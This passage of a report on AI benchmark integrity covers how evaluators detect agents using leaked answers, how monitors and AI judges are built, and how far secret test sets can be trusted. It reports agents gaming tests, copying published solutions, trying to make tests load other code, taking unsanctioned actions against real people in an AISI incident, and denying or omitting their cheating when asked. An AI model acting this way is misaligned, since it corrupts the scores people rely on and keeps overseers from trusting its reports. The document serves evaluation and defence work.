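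*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, recomputes each submission's score on both public and hidden data and gives the results to AI judges as further evidence. A much higher score on the public data suggests that the agent fitted its program to that data.

A transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls is not enough on its own to show whether the agent used leaked material. Zheng and colleagues point out that it omits which folders the operator made available, which files reached the evaluator and where the score came from. They tested whether a detector could distinguish runs that used a weakness from runs that only had access to one. A detector with only the transcripts was 36% accurate, while their system, BenchShield, which also had records from the evaluation's infrastructure, was 96% accurate. They selected the runs themselves, so the difference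 may be smaller elsewhere.

Network records can also show behaviour that nobody was looking for. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

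The operator should write all these records outside the agent's container, where the agent can't edit them. The operator should also keep them with the private files, because the log will include any answers the agent found.

### Reachable, used and credited

To show that leaked material raised a score, an auditor has to prove that the agent could reach the material, that it used it, and that it earned credit by doing so. A run can look suspicious even when one of these is not true.

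On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, all 14 models in CAISI's records tried to guess the secret string on at least one exercise. They combined words and clues from the task description, and NIST reports that they never succeeded. The guesses were attempts to avoid the intended work, but they don't show that the models had access to the string.

In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, the agent had to write a fast program that joins two tables. The expected number of matches and a checksum of the result were in a folder the agent could read, so its program could have returned them without joining the tables. Shao and colleagues found that the agent wrote a genuine join and neither read the stored values nor copied them into its program.

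OpenAI's o3 used leaked material on SWE-bench Verified. It installed a newer version of the library it was meant to repair, then tried to make the tests load that version instead of its own code. NIST reports that this never worked.

Use is usually the hardest of the three to prove, because an honest solution can resemble the leaked one. The best evidence is a record of the agent opening the material, followed by distinctive details from it appearing in work that the evaluator credits. Luo and colleagues describe such a run on the coding benchmark SWE Atlas. The agent asked a public website for the "verbatim" source of the test file it was supposed to write. The file's structure and expected values then appeared in its submission, which passed.

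Timestamps are useful too. If an agent opened `case_17.json` only after its last edit to the order-report tool, the file can't have influenced the tool.

### How HackDetect examines a run

HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues published in July 2026, looks for this evidence in saved records. It doesn't repeat the task or change the score. It works in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the rules of the task: what the agent had to do, what it was allowed to use, what should have stayed hidden and how the evaluator awarded points.
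2. A filter selects possible evidence, such as a command, an opened file or an unusual score, and saves a pointer to its exact place in the records.
3. An AI judge considers one piece of evidence at a time and decides whether it shows that hidden material was reachable, that the agent used it and that the use earned credit. The judge has to cite the records for its conclusions.
4. HackDetect checks the citations against the records and rejects any that point to an event, file or line that doesn't exist.

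The rules have to come first because the same action can be harmless or damaging. In the order-report task, opening `samples/refunds.csv` and opening `expected/case_17.json` look alike in a log, and only the rules show that the second file should have been hidden.

The filter is designed to select too much, because the judge can dismiss a false alarm but never sees evidence the filter leaves out. The judge can open more of the saved files if it needs context, but it can't run commands or use the network. It records whether the agent ignored the material, came across it, used it deliberately or built something to exploit it. If part of the proof is missing, the judge has to identify that part.

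The citation check catches evidence invented by the judge. It is less likely to catch a misreading of a real file, so people still need to check some of the results.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with an AutoLab task on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The agent had to search for a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata mentioned a known, publicly documented network with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that network and received full marks, and the trace contained no sign that it had searched for one. According to HackDetect, the score measured the agent's ability to reproduce a published answer. That seems right, although Shao and colleagues don't say whether the agent looked the network up or remembered it from training. If the agent remembered it, blocking access to files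 and websites would not have changed the result.

### What HackDetect found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces, or records of runs, from 15 benchmarks. They did not choose the traces in the same way for every benchmark, which limits how far the rates can be compared:

| Benchmark | Traces | Traces with a finding | Which traces |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Passing runs by two models |
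| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One for each task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Suspicious runs only |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Suspicious runs only |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | No selection for suspicion |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 | No selection for suspicion |

The two highest rates are almost equal but measure different things. On Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 passed 494 of 960 attempts. In most of the flagged runs, the agent found the paper on which the task was based and copied its solution. So 67.0% is the share of passing runs with a misleading score. Those runs make up about 34% of all attempts.

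The AutoLab figure counts tasks with a weakness, whether or not the agent used it, so it doesn't show that agents cheated on two-thirds of the tasks. For example, it includes the table-joining task, where the agent did honest work. Eleven of the 24 weaknesses were faults in the scoring, such as timing a program repeatedly on the same input, and didn't involve leaked files or published answers.

Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. According to the labels, the agent copied from the source paper in 38 runs, derived the answer itself in 12, and answered from memory without using tools in three. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 runs with copying, two of the 12 in which the agent derived the answer, and none of the three answered from memory. So 94% of its flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the runs with copying.

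The 94% figure depends on how common copying is. Suppose that agents copied in only 50 of 1,000 runs and that HackDetect made errors at the same rates. It would flag about 38 of those 50 runs and about 158 of the 950 honest ones, so only one flag in five would be right. HackDetect wrongly flags fewer runs on some benchmarks, as it flagged none of the 820 traces in five of the groups it audited. It also matched all 21 human labels in a sample from MLS-Bench, which included runs where the agent read a hidden file without using it. An operator should label a sample from each new benchmark, because the error rates may not carry over.

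Shao and colleagues calculated the Mislead gap, the score with the shortcut minus the score without it, for only five cases, because few had a usable comparison:

| Case | Gap | Source of the comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 | New score after checking that the submission was valid |
| An *EdgeBench* agent used a source of correct answers | 0.859 | Scores from the benchmark's developers |
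| An *EdgeBench* agent worked out answers from feedback | 0.835 | Scores from the benchmark's developers |
| A program used a pattern in how the data were generated | 0.621 | A test that the researchers constructed |
| Frontier Science agents copied source papers | 0.447 | Runs without close copying |

The gaps in the paper's summary range from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest came from a faulty evaluator in a case where the agent submitted nothing, so it doesn't involve leaked information. The smallest is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the others, which averaged 0.403. Some of that difference may have other causes, because these were different runs rather than the same runs repeated without the paper.

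### Transcript review at CAISI

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a reviewing system in which several AI models examine each one. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes what each reviewer receives:

- a rubric for that benchmark, with a category for each known kind of cheating and one for anything else
- examples of behaviour that does and doesn't belong in each category
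- the full transcript of the run
- the original score and the intended solution

Each reviewer reports any violations, gives its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant messages, so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI averages the reviewers' confidence and reports detections with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case in its published results.

CAISI developed the rubric by trial and error. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, starting with overzealous reviewers helped, for example by asking them to flag every internet search. People could discard the false alarms but would never have seen the cases that a cautious reviewer missed. When reviewers disagreed about a run, CAISI looked for an unclear rule in the rubric and rewrote it.

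Giving the reviewer the intended solution helps because a reviewer that doesn't know it can mistake an unusual but legitimate approach for a shortcut. This mistake was particularly common on hacking exercises, where their authors hide the secret string in many different ways. Giving the reviewer the solution also creates another copy for the operator to protect. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request.

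CAISI also tells its reviewers whether the agent passed, because they struggled to infer this from the transcript. Jain's auditor at Cursor didn't see the result, which guards against bias. An operator could get both benefits by first asking the reviewer what the agent did, then revealing the score and asking whether the behaviour earned credit.

Luo and colleagues have a second AI judge challenge the first judge's verdict instead of averaging verdicts. If the first judge accepts a pass as legitimate, the second looks for proof of a violation. If the first rejects the pass, the second checks whether the evidence supports the rejection. Another model settles any disagreement. This process changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

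Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand as legitimate, unearned through reward hacking, or unearned for another reason. They agreed on 31 runs, and the AI judges gave the same labels for all 31. But the comparison left out the eight runs they disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to judge.

Other evaluators can now reuse much of this work. CAISI, AISI and others have written a guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which uses the open-source tool Inspect Scout for its examples. AISI built the tool with Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

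### Patterns across many runs

A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time can miss a leak that is obvious when runs are compared. Meerkat, the method used in DebugML's audit, clusters transcripts from many runs and looks for patterns that don't appear in any single transcript.

For example, suppose thirty agents attempt the order-report task and twelve choose the same unusual name for a function. Each transcript may look like honest work on its own, since programmers can name a function whatever they like. Twelve identical choices suggest a common source, such as an instruction file that the harness loads or a solution left in a shared cache. The operator can then search the prompts and files of those twelve runs for the name.

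A cluster is a reason to investigate but isn't proof of a leak. The twelve agents might use the same underlying model, which could favour that name for reasons unrelated to the task. The auditor still has to find the material and show that it reached the agents.

### Why asking the agent is not enough

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by AISI, examines cheating in AISI's own cyber evaluations, where an agent has to find a secret string in a simulated computer system. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is forbidden or outside the task's scope. This includes searching the web for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems that aren't part of the exercise.

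AISI used an AI monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

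AISI warns that its rates of attempted cheating are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates also don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores, because they count attempts whether or not they succeeded. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected them.

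The researchers also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working also often left out the cheating, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

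An agent's admission can still help an auditor find the relevant part of a run. But a denial, or reasoning that doesn't mention the leak, shouldn't clear the agent if the records show that it opened the expected report and copied the totals.

### Is it cheating to read a codebase?

Some of the models that AISI questioned described their actions as allowed, and AISI acknowledges that the models may have misunderstood the rules. Good programmers also read unfamiliar code, search its history and look at its tests, so an auditor who treats these actions as suspicious may penalise agents for working well.

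CAISI made this mistake in its rules for CVE-Bench, in which agents attack a server through a known security flaw. The old prompt told agents to use only the files provided. But human security researchers often download a program's source code to study it, so CAISI now allows this but forbids agents from looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers.

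As the objection says, reading the Git history is a proper way to explore a project, but an agent that finds the repair there hasn't shown that it can fix the bug, so its score is still unreliable. A programmer at work couldn't find the repair that way because nobody would have written it yet.

It helps to judge the agent's conduct separately from the validity of its score. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if evidence shows that the agent deliberately exploited something and that the exploit affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. They can still classify a pass as unearned without evidence of intent, so an operator can correct a score without accusing the model of dishonesty.

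### What to do with an affected run

The operator can discard an affected run, count it as a failure or repeat it with the leak closed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It uses a leak on 30 and passes them all, and passes 49 of the other 70 honestly. With the leak closed, it would pass 12 of the 30. Its honest score is therefore 61%, but the reported score depends on what the operator does:

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Reported score | Error |
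|---|---:|---|
| Keep them as passes | 79% | 18 points too high |
| Discard them | 70% | 9 points too high |
| Count them as failures | 49% | 12 points too low |
| Repeat them with the leak closed | 61% | None, if the repair removes only the leak |

Discarding runs raises the score here because the agent used the leak on tasks that were harder for it. If those tasks had been easier than the rest, discarding the runs would have lowered the score. Discarding runs also makes agents harder to compare, because each may be scored on a different set of tasks.

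Counting runs that used leaked material as failures assumes the agent would have failed all of them without the leak. The penalty may still be reasonable if the prompt forbade using the material, but the score then measures obedience as well as skill. If the harness put the answers in the prompt, the agent broke no rule and the penalty makes no sense.

The choice can matter enormously. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The same set of runs gave three very different estimates:

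| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

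CAISI suggests discarding affected runs when violations are rare and, when they are common, adding an AI judge that automatically fails those runs. Discarding three runs in a thousand can hardly change a score. But when a third of the runs are affected, failing them automatically can introduce a large error, and every mistake by the judge also changes the score, so the runs are worth repeating.

The operator should close the leak and then repeat every run that used it, including failed runs, because the agent might have passed those by working honestly. If the operator leaves the leak open and reruns each task until the agent happens not to use it, the score may be too high. Agents may look for answers when they get stuck, so this method may select the attempts in which the agent didn't get stuck.

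After a repair, the operator also has to audit the new runs. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a repair blocked the route through the Git history, and repeating the recorded command no longer revealed the answer. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, they ran new attempts with two models. None reached the hidden material, and one passed.

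In another of their cases, three models passed a robot-modelling task by downloading a published description of the robot from different repositories. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off external network access. Each model then tried the task three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed. Counting the original passes as failures would have given nearly the same result for this task, but the operator could only have learned that by running it again.

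## What does secrecy cost, and how can outsiders still check the benchmark?

Luo and colleagues were able to find the second copy of the hidden test because they had the task's image and the records of each run. Someone with only the published score couldn't have found it. Keeping test cases from agents usually means keeping them from other researchers too, since anything on the public web can reach an agent or its training data.

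### Errors that outsiders can't find

Two audits by OpenAI show how much people can find when they have the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that o3 often failed, but those 82 problems alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

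In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct program doesn't need. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task for the algebra library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

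Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that these problems were hard. People could notice `get_annotation` only by reading the test, and the SymPy mismatch only by comparing the tests with the developers' original change.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro mentioned earlier worked in a similar way, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own environment, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code clarified an unclear instruction. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, which found 249 broken tasks, five engineers checked each flagged task using its description, tests and reference solution. OpenAI's estimate that about 30%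 of the public tasks are broken lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share may be higher.

The first audit also tested whether models had memorised the answers. GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and reference solution, and had 15 turns to elicit details from another model. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's fix from little more than the task's identifier. Outsiders couldn't run this test on a secret benchmark, because they would have no reference solution to compare with, but models could memorise these answers only because the answers were public.

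Publication made the audits possible, but not quick. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the benchmark's release, even though three experts had reviewed each task beforehand. An operator can also give the same materials to engineers who agree to keep them confidential. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and wants experienced developers to write new, purpose-built benchmarks. It had already called for privately authored ones.

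A confidential audit loses the help of anyone who was not invited. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench repaired 19 tasks after users reported faults or the team found them in leaderboard runs. Users of SWE-bench Verified reported the Git history leak, and CAISI points out that they could then assess its effect on the leaderboard because the run records were public. An operator who hides the cases should therefore pay for regular audits and offer a way to report suspicious results.

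### Trusting whoever holds the cases

Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the hidden tests to test every model the same way, and the holder may have a stake in the ranking. Cursor, for example, runs CursorBench and trains its own model, Composer. The market research firm IDC (2026) notes that SpaceX now controls both Cursor and the Grok models. Cursor offers Grok 4.7 to its customers and reports that it scores 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. The research organisation Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm Cursor's results.

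Private code can also end up in training data. Cursor disclosed that the training data for Grok 4.5 accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was. The company deserves credit for publishing this, because outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

The way Cursor collects tasks may cause a subtler bias. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that the company traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. If one model wrote much of the reference code, AI graders that compare answers with that code might favour the same model. Cursor could test this by grouping tasks by the model that wrote the original code and reporting scores for each group.

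Public benchmarks also require trust, because companies often report their own scores. Cursor notes that its comparison of models on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench uses self-reported scores for other companies' models. However, a sceptic can rerun a public benchmark, unlike a secret one.

### Repeating a result

Two evaluators may run the same public benchmark under different conditions without knowing it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setup was correct. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes fixes that removed the Git history and blocked GitHub, but warns that the official Harbor images may still lack them. Someone who downloads those images could get a higher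 score for the same model.

Secrecy also makes scores harder to compare when the holder changes the tasks. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and Jain warns that scores are comparable only within one version. If a new model scores higher on a new version, outsiders can't run an older model on that version to find out whether the tasks became easier. The holder can, so it should rerun a few older models on each new version and publish their scores.

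Version numbers can help too. Terminal-Bench increases the first part of its version number whenever a change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires evaluators to rerun their trials. A hidden benchmark can follow the same rule without revealing any cases.

### Working without the network

Closing the network and removing the project's history also makes the work less like real engineering. After reviewing how agents had used the internet, most often to install software, CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. On hacking exercises, agents also read documentation and used FactorDB, an online database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography problems. For these exercises, CAISI lets agents install software and visit a list of approved websites.

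Adams and colleagues at Poolside object that web search is a vital skill, so an agent without it differs from the product customers use. They are trying to keep web access open, using a prompt that forbids copying and AI judges to detect it. But they acknowledge that such judges catch only kinds of cheating that people have already identified.

Jain accepts restrictions for benchmarks built from old public bugs, but prefers private code so that agents can use their normal tools. These positions are compatible. Restrictions are worth the loss of realism when the developers' repair is on GitHub. The operator can leave the network open if no repair is online, although the agent may then reveal parts of the task in its searches.

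For the order-report task, the operator could install the libraries it needs and their manuals before the run, then switch the network off. This would work poorly for a task that requires current information from many websites. For such a task, the operator could keep the network open and use unpublished material.

### Ways to let outsiders check

The operator can publish the grading code and some of the cases. The code needn't reveal the expected answers, as discussed earlier for SplitBench. Outsiders can then check the grading rules and look for faults in the published cases. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks while keeping the rest hidden.

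A published sample of test cases is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. Suppose the operator of the order-report task writes 60 cases and publishes 20 at random. If 18 of the 60 were faulty, about the rate in SWE-bench Pro, the sample would miss all of them only once in about 8,000 draws. If six were faulty, it would miss all six 8% of the time, and if only one were faulty, it would miss that one 67% of the time. The sample could also mislead outsiders if the operator picked the best cases by hand.

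A cryptographic hash can prevent hand-picking and later changes. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can practically find a different file that has the same hash. The operator would use it as follows:

1. Add a long random number to each of the sixty cases and its expected report, and compute the hash of each package.
2. Publish all sixty hashes, with the date, before any agent runs.
3. Let a public lottery held after that date choose the twenty cases to release.
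4. Release the other forty packages when the benchmark retires, so that anyone can recompute their hashes.

The random numbers matter because some answers are easy to guess. Without them, an outsider who knew the rest of the package could take a case with only two possible answers, hash both versions, and see which one matched.

The hashes prove that the operator didn't replace a case after seeing the results, but not that the case was fair or that the published scores came from running it. They also make repairs awkward, because a corrected case has a new hash. The operator should publish the new hash with the reason for the change and keep the old one on record.

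An independent body can inspect the cases or run the tests itself, as NIST plans to do with its blind data. This is the best answer to a conflict of interest, but the public then has to trust the inspectors, who also hold another copy of the cases. Inspection also takes a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which required at least 1,430 reviews. Inspectors can also disagree. The engineers and the AI-assisted review agreed on what was wrong with a task 74% of the time.

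A closed submission server lets outsiders test their agents without receiving the test cases. *SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) describes one built for 457 hidden coding tasks. A researcher submits a configuration file that names the agent's container image and the commands to start it. The server runs the agent, scores its work, removes identifying details from the logs, and returns the logs and results. The researcher must trust the server's operator to run the agent correctly and must hand over the agent, which a company may not want to do.

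Releasing old cases when they retire lets outsiders audit them fully, but only after people have relied on the scores. By then, customers may have chosen a model because of a faulty test. The released cases can also help developers train for the next version if it uses similar ones. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026), in *Open Security Benchmark*, propose replacing a benchmark's data regularly so that memorised answers lose their value. They warn that this doesn't stop developers from tuning agents to the questions and data format, which stay the same.

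I would not rely on any one of these methods.

For most benchmarks, a randomly chosen public sample and a confidential audit by paid engineers would cover the largest risks at a reasonable cost. The hashes add almost nothing to that cost.

### What the server and the model provider learn

A submission server has to show its tasks to an agent whose code comes from outside. An agent with network access could send the tasks to its developer, or disguise them in the logs so that the server fails to remove them. The records in Kio's dataset also include the developers' repair and the tests, so anyone who puts these records in an agent's container has to strip those fields first.

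A benchmark hidden from the public can still be exposed to the companies whose models it ranks, because the company that runs a model also learns about the tasks. Kio's two test agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o through an online service, which received the task descriptions and whatever code the agents sent. Similarly, if Cursor tests another company's model on that company's servers, that company receives parts of Cursor's private code.

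In the order-report task, the provider would receive the README, the source code and every version of the tool that the agent wrote, but not the forty cases or the expected reports. However, a correct tool written during the run is as useful as the reference solution. If the provider trained a later model on that run, the model could pass the same task from memory.

If an AI judge needs the expected answer, the company that runs the judge receives it. Engelberg and colleagues suggest running judges on the organisation's own machines so that confidential data never leave them. This protects the data only during grading. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the data the agent reads during the test. The operator can run both the agent's model and the judge locally, or get a contract that forbids the provider from keeping the requests or training on them,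 though outsiders can't easily check that the provider complies.

### Benchmarks built on unpublished material

Five sets of tasks show how much the word "private" can cover:

| Set of tasks | Where the tasks come from | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Cursor engineers' work, much of it on internal code | Scores, costs and number of steps |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial set | 276 tasks from startups' private code | Results |
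| SWE-bench Pro, held-out set | 858 tasks from projects not used in the public set | The size and purpose of the set |
| SWE-bench-secret | 457 tasks from three popular GitHub projects | The method, results and anonymised logs |
| Open Security Benchmark, private packs | An organisation's own security data | The shared method and the public packs |

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that the startups' code cannot be released for legal reasons, so outsiders may never be able to audit that set. The held-out set mirrors the public one and is used to test for overfitting. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, its developer might have trained on the public tasks. Outsiders can check SWE-bench Pro more easily than CursorBench because they can at least examine public tasks of the same kind.

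SWE-bench-secret hides which tasks it uses, but the code and repairs are public. Kio acknowledges that researchers may be able to identify the projects. A model could also have been trained on the repairs, or could find them on GitHub during a run.

Kio tested two agents on 58 of the tasks. SWE-agent solved one (1.7%) and AutoCodeRover solved two (3.4%), compared with 18.3% and 19.0% on public tasks. Kio attributes the drop partly to the models' exposure to public benchmarks, but the hidden tasks may have been harder. Every task the agents solved dated from 2024, the year the models were least likely to have seen in training. However, almost all the 2024 tasks came from one project and the older tasks came from the other two, so the experiment can't separate a task's age from its difficulty.

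The Open Security Benchmark tests whether agents can answer questions about an organisation's security, such as which former employees still have access to its cloud accounts. Its public packs contain 127 questions about invented companies. For a private pack, an organisation supplies its own data and expected answers, and the results stay out of public comparisons. Outsiders can't check those results, but they don't need to because the organisation is testing an agent for its own use. Engelberg and colleagues also plan a public leaderboard with hidden answers, which would need the outside checks described above.

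### What a report should disclose

When evaluators can't share transcripts, CAISI recommends that they describe the configuration of the runs and how they reviewed them for cheating. Jain likewise asks teams to make their setup clear when they report results. A report on the order-report task could include the following, with invented details:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Task version 2.0, harness version and hash of the image |
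| Access while working | Network off; Git history up to the starting commit; administrator rights |
| Access during scoring | The tool can read one input at a time; expected reports stay outside its container |
| Feedback and attempts | Scores on separate practice cases; one final submission |
| Holder and interests | A university holds the cases; it sells no model |
| Other parties with access | Two paid auditors have the cases; model providers received the README and source code |
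| Checks before the runs | Searches for copies, a network test and an authorised attack; last repeated after the image changed |
| Review of the runs | AI review of all 200 runs; people checked every flag and 20 unflagged runs |
| Affected runs | Three used a leaked file; the operator closed the leak and repeated them |
| Outside checks | Twenty public cases; hashes of all sixty; release of the rest in 2028 |

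The entry on access should state the actual settings, because "sandboxed" could describe a container with an open network. The entry on affected runs should give the original and repeated scores, so readers can see how much the leak affected the scores. If the operator discovers a leak after publication, the report needs a dated correction, like the one on Cursor's leaderboard for Grok 4.5.

None of these details reveals a hidden test case. If an operator fears that describing the separation would help an agent get around it, the operator should fix the separation before publishing a score.
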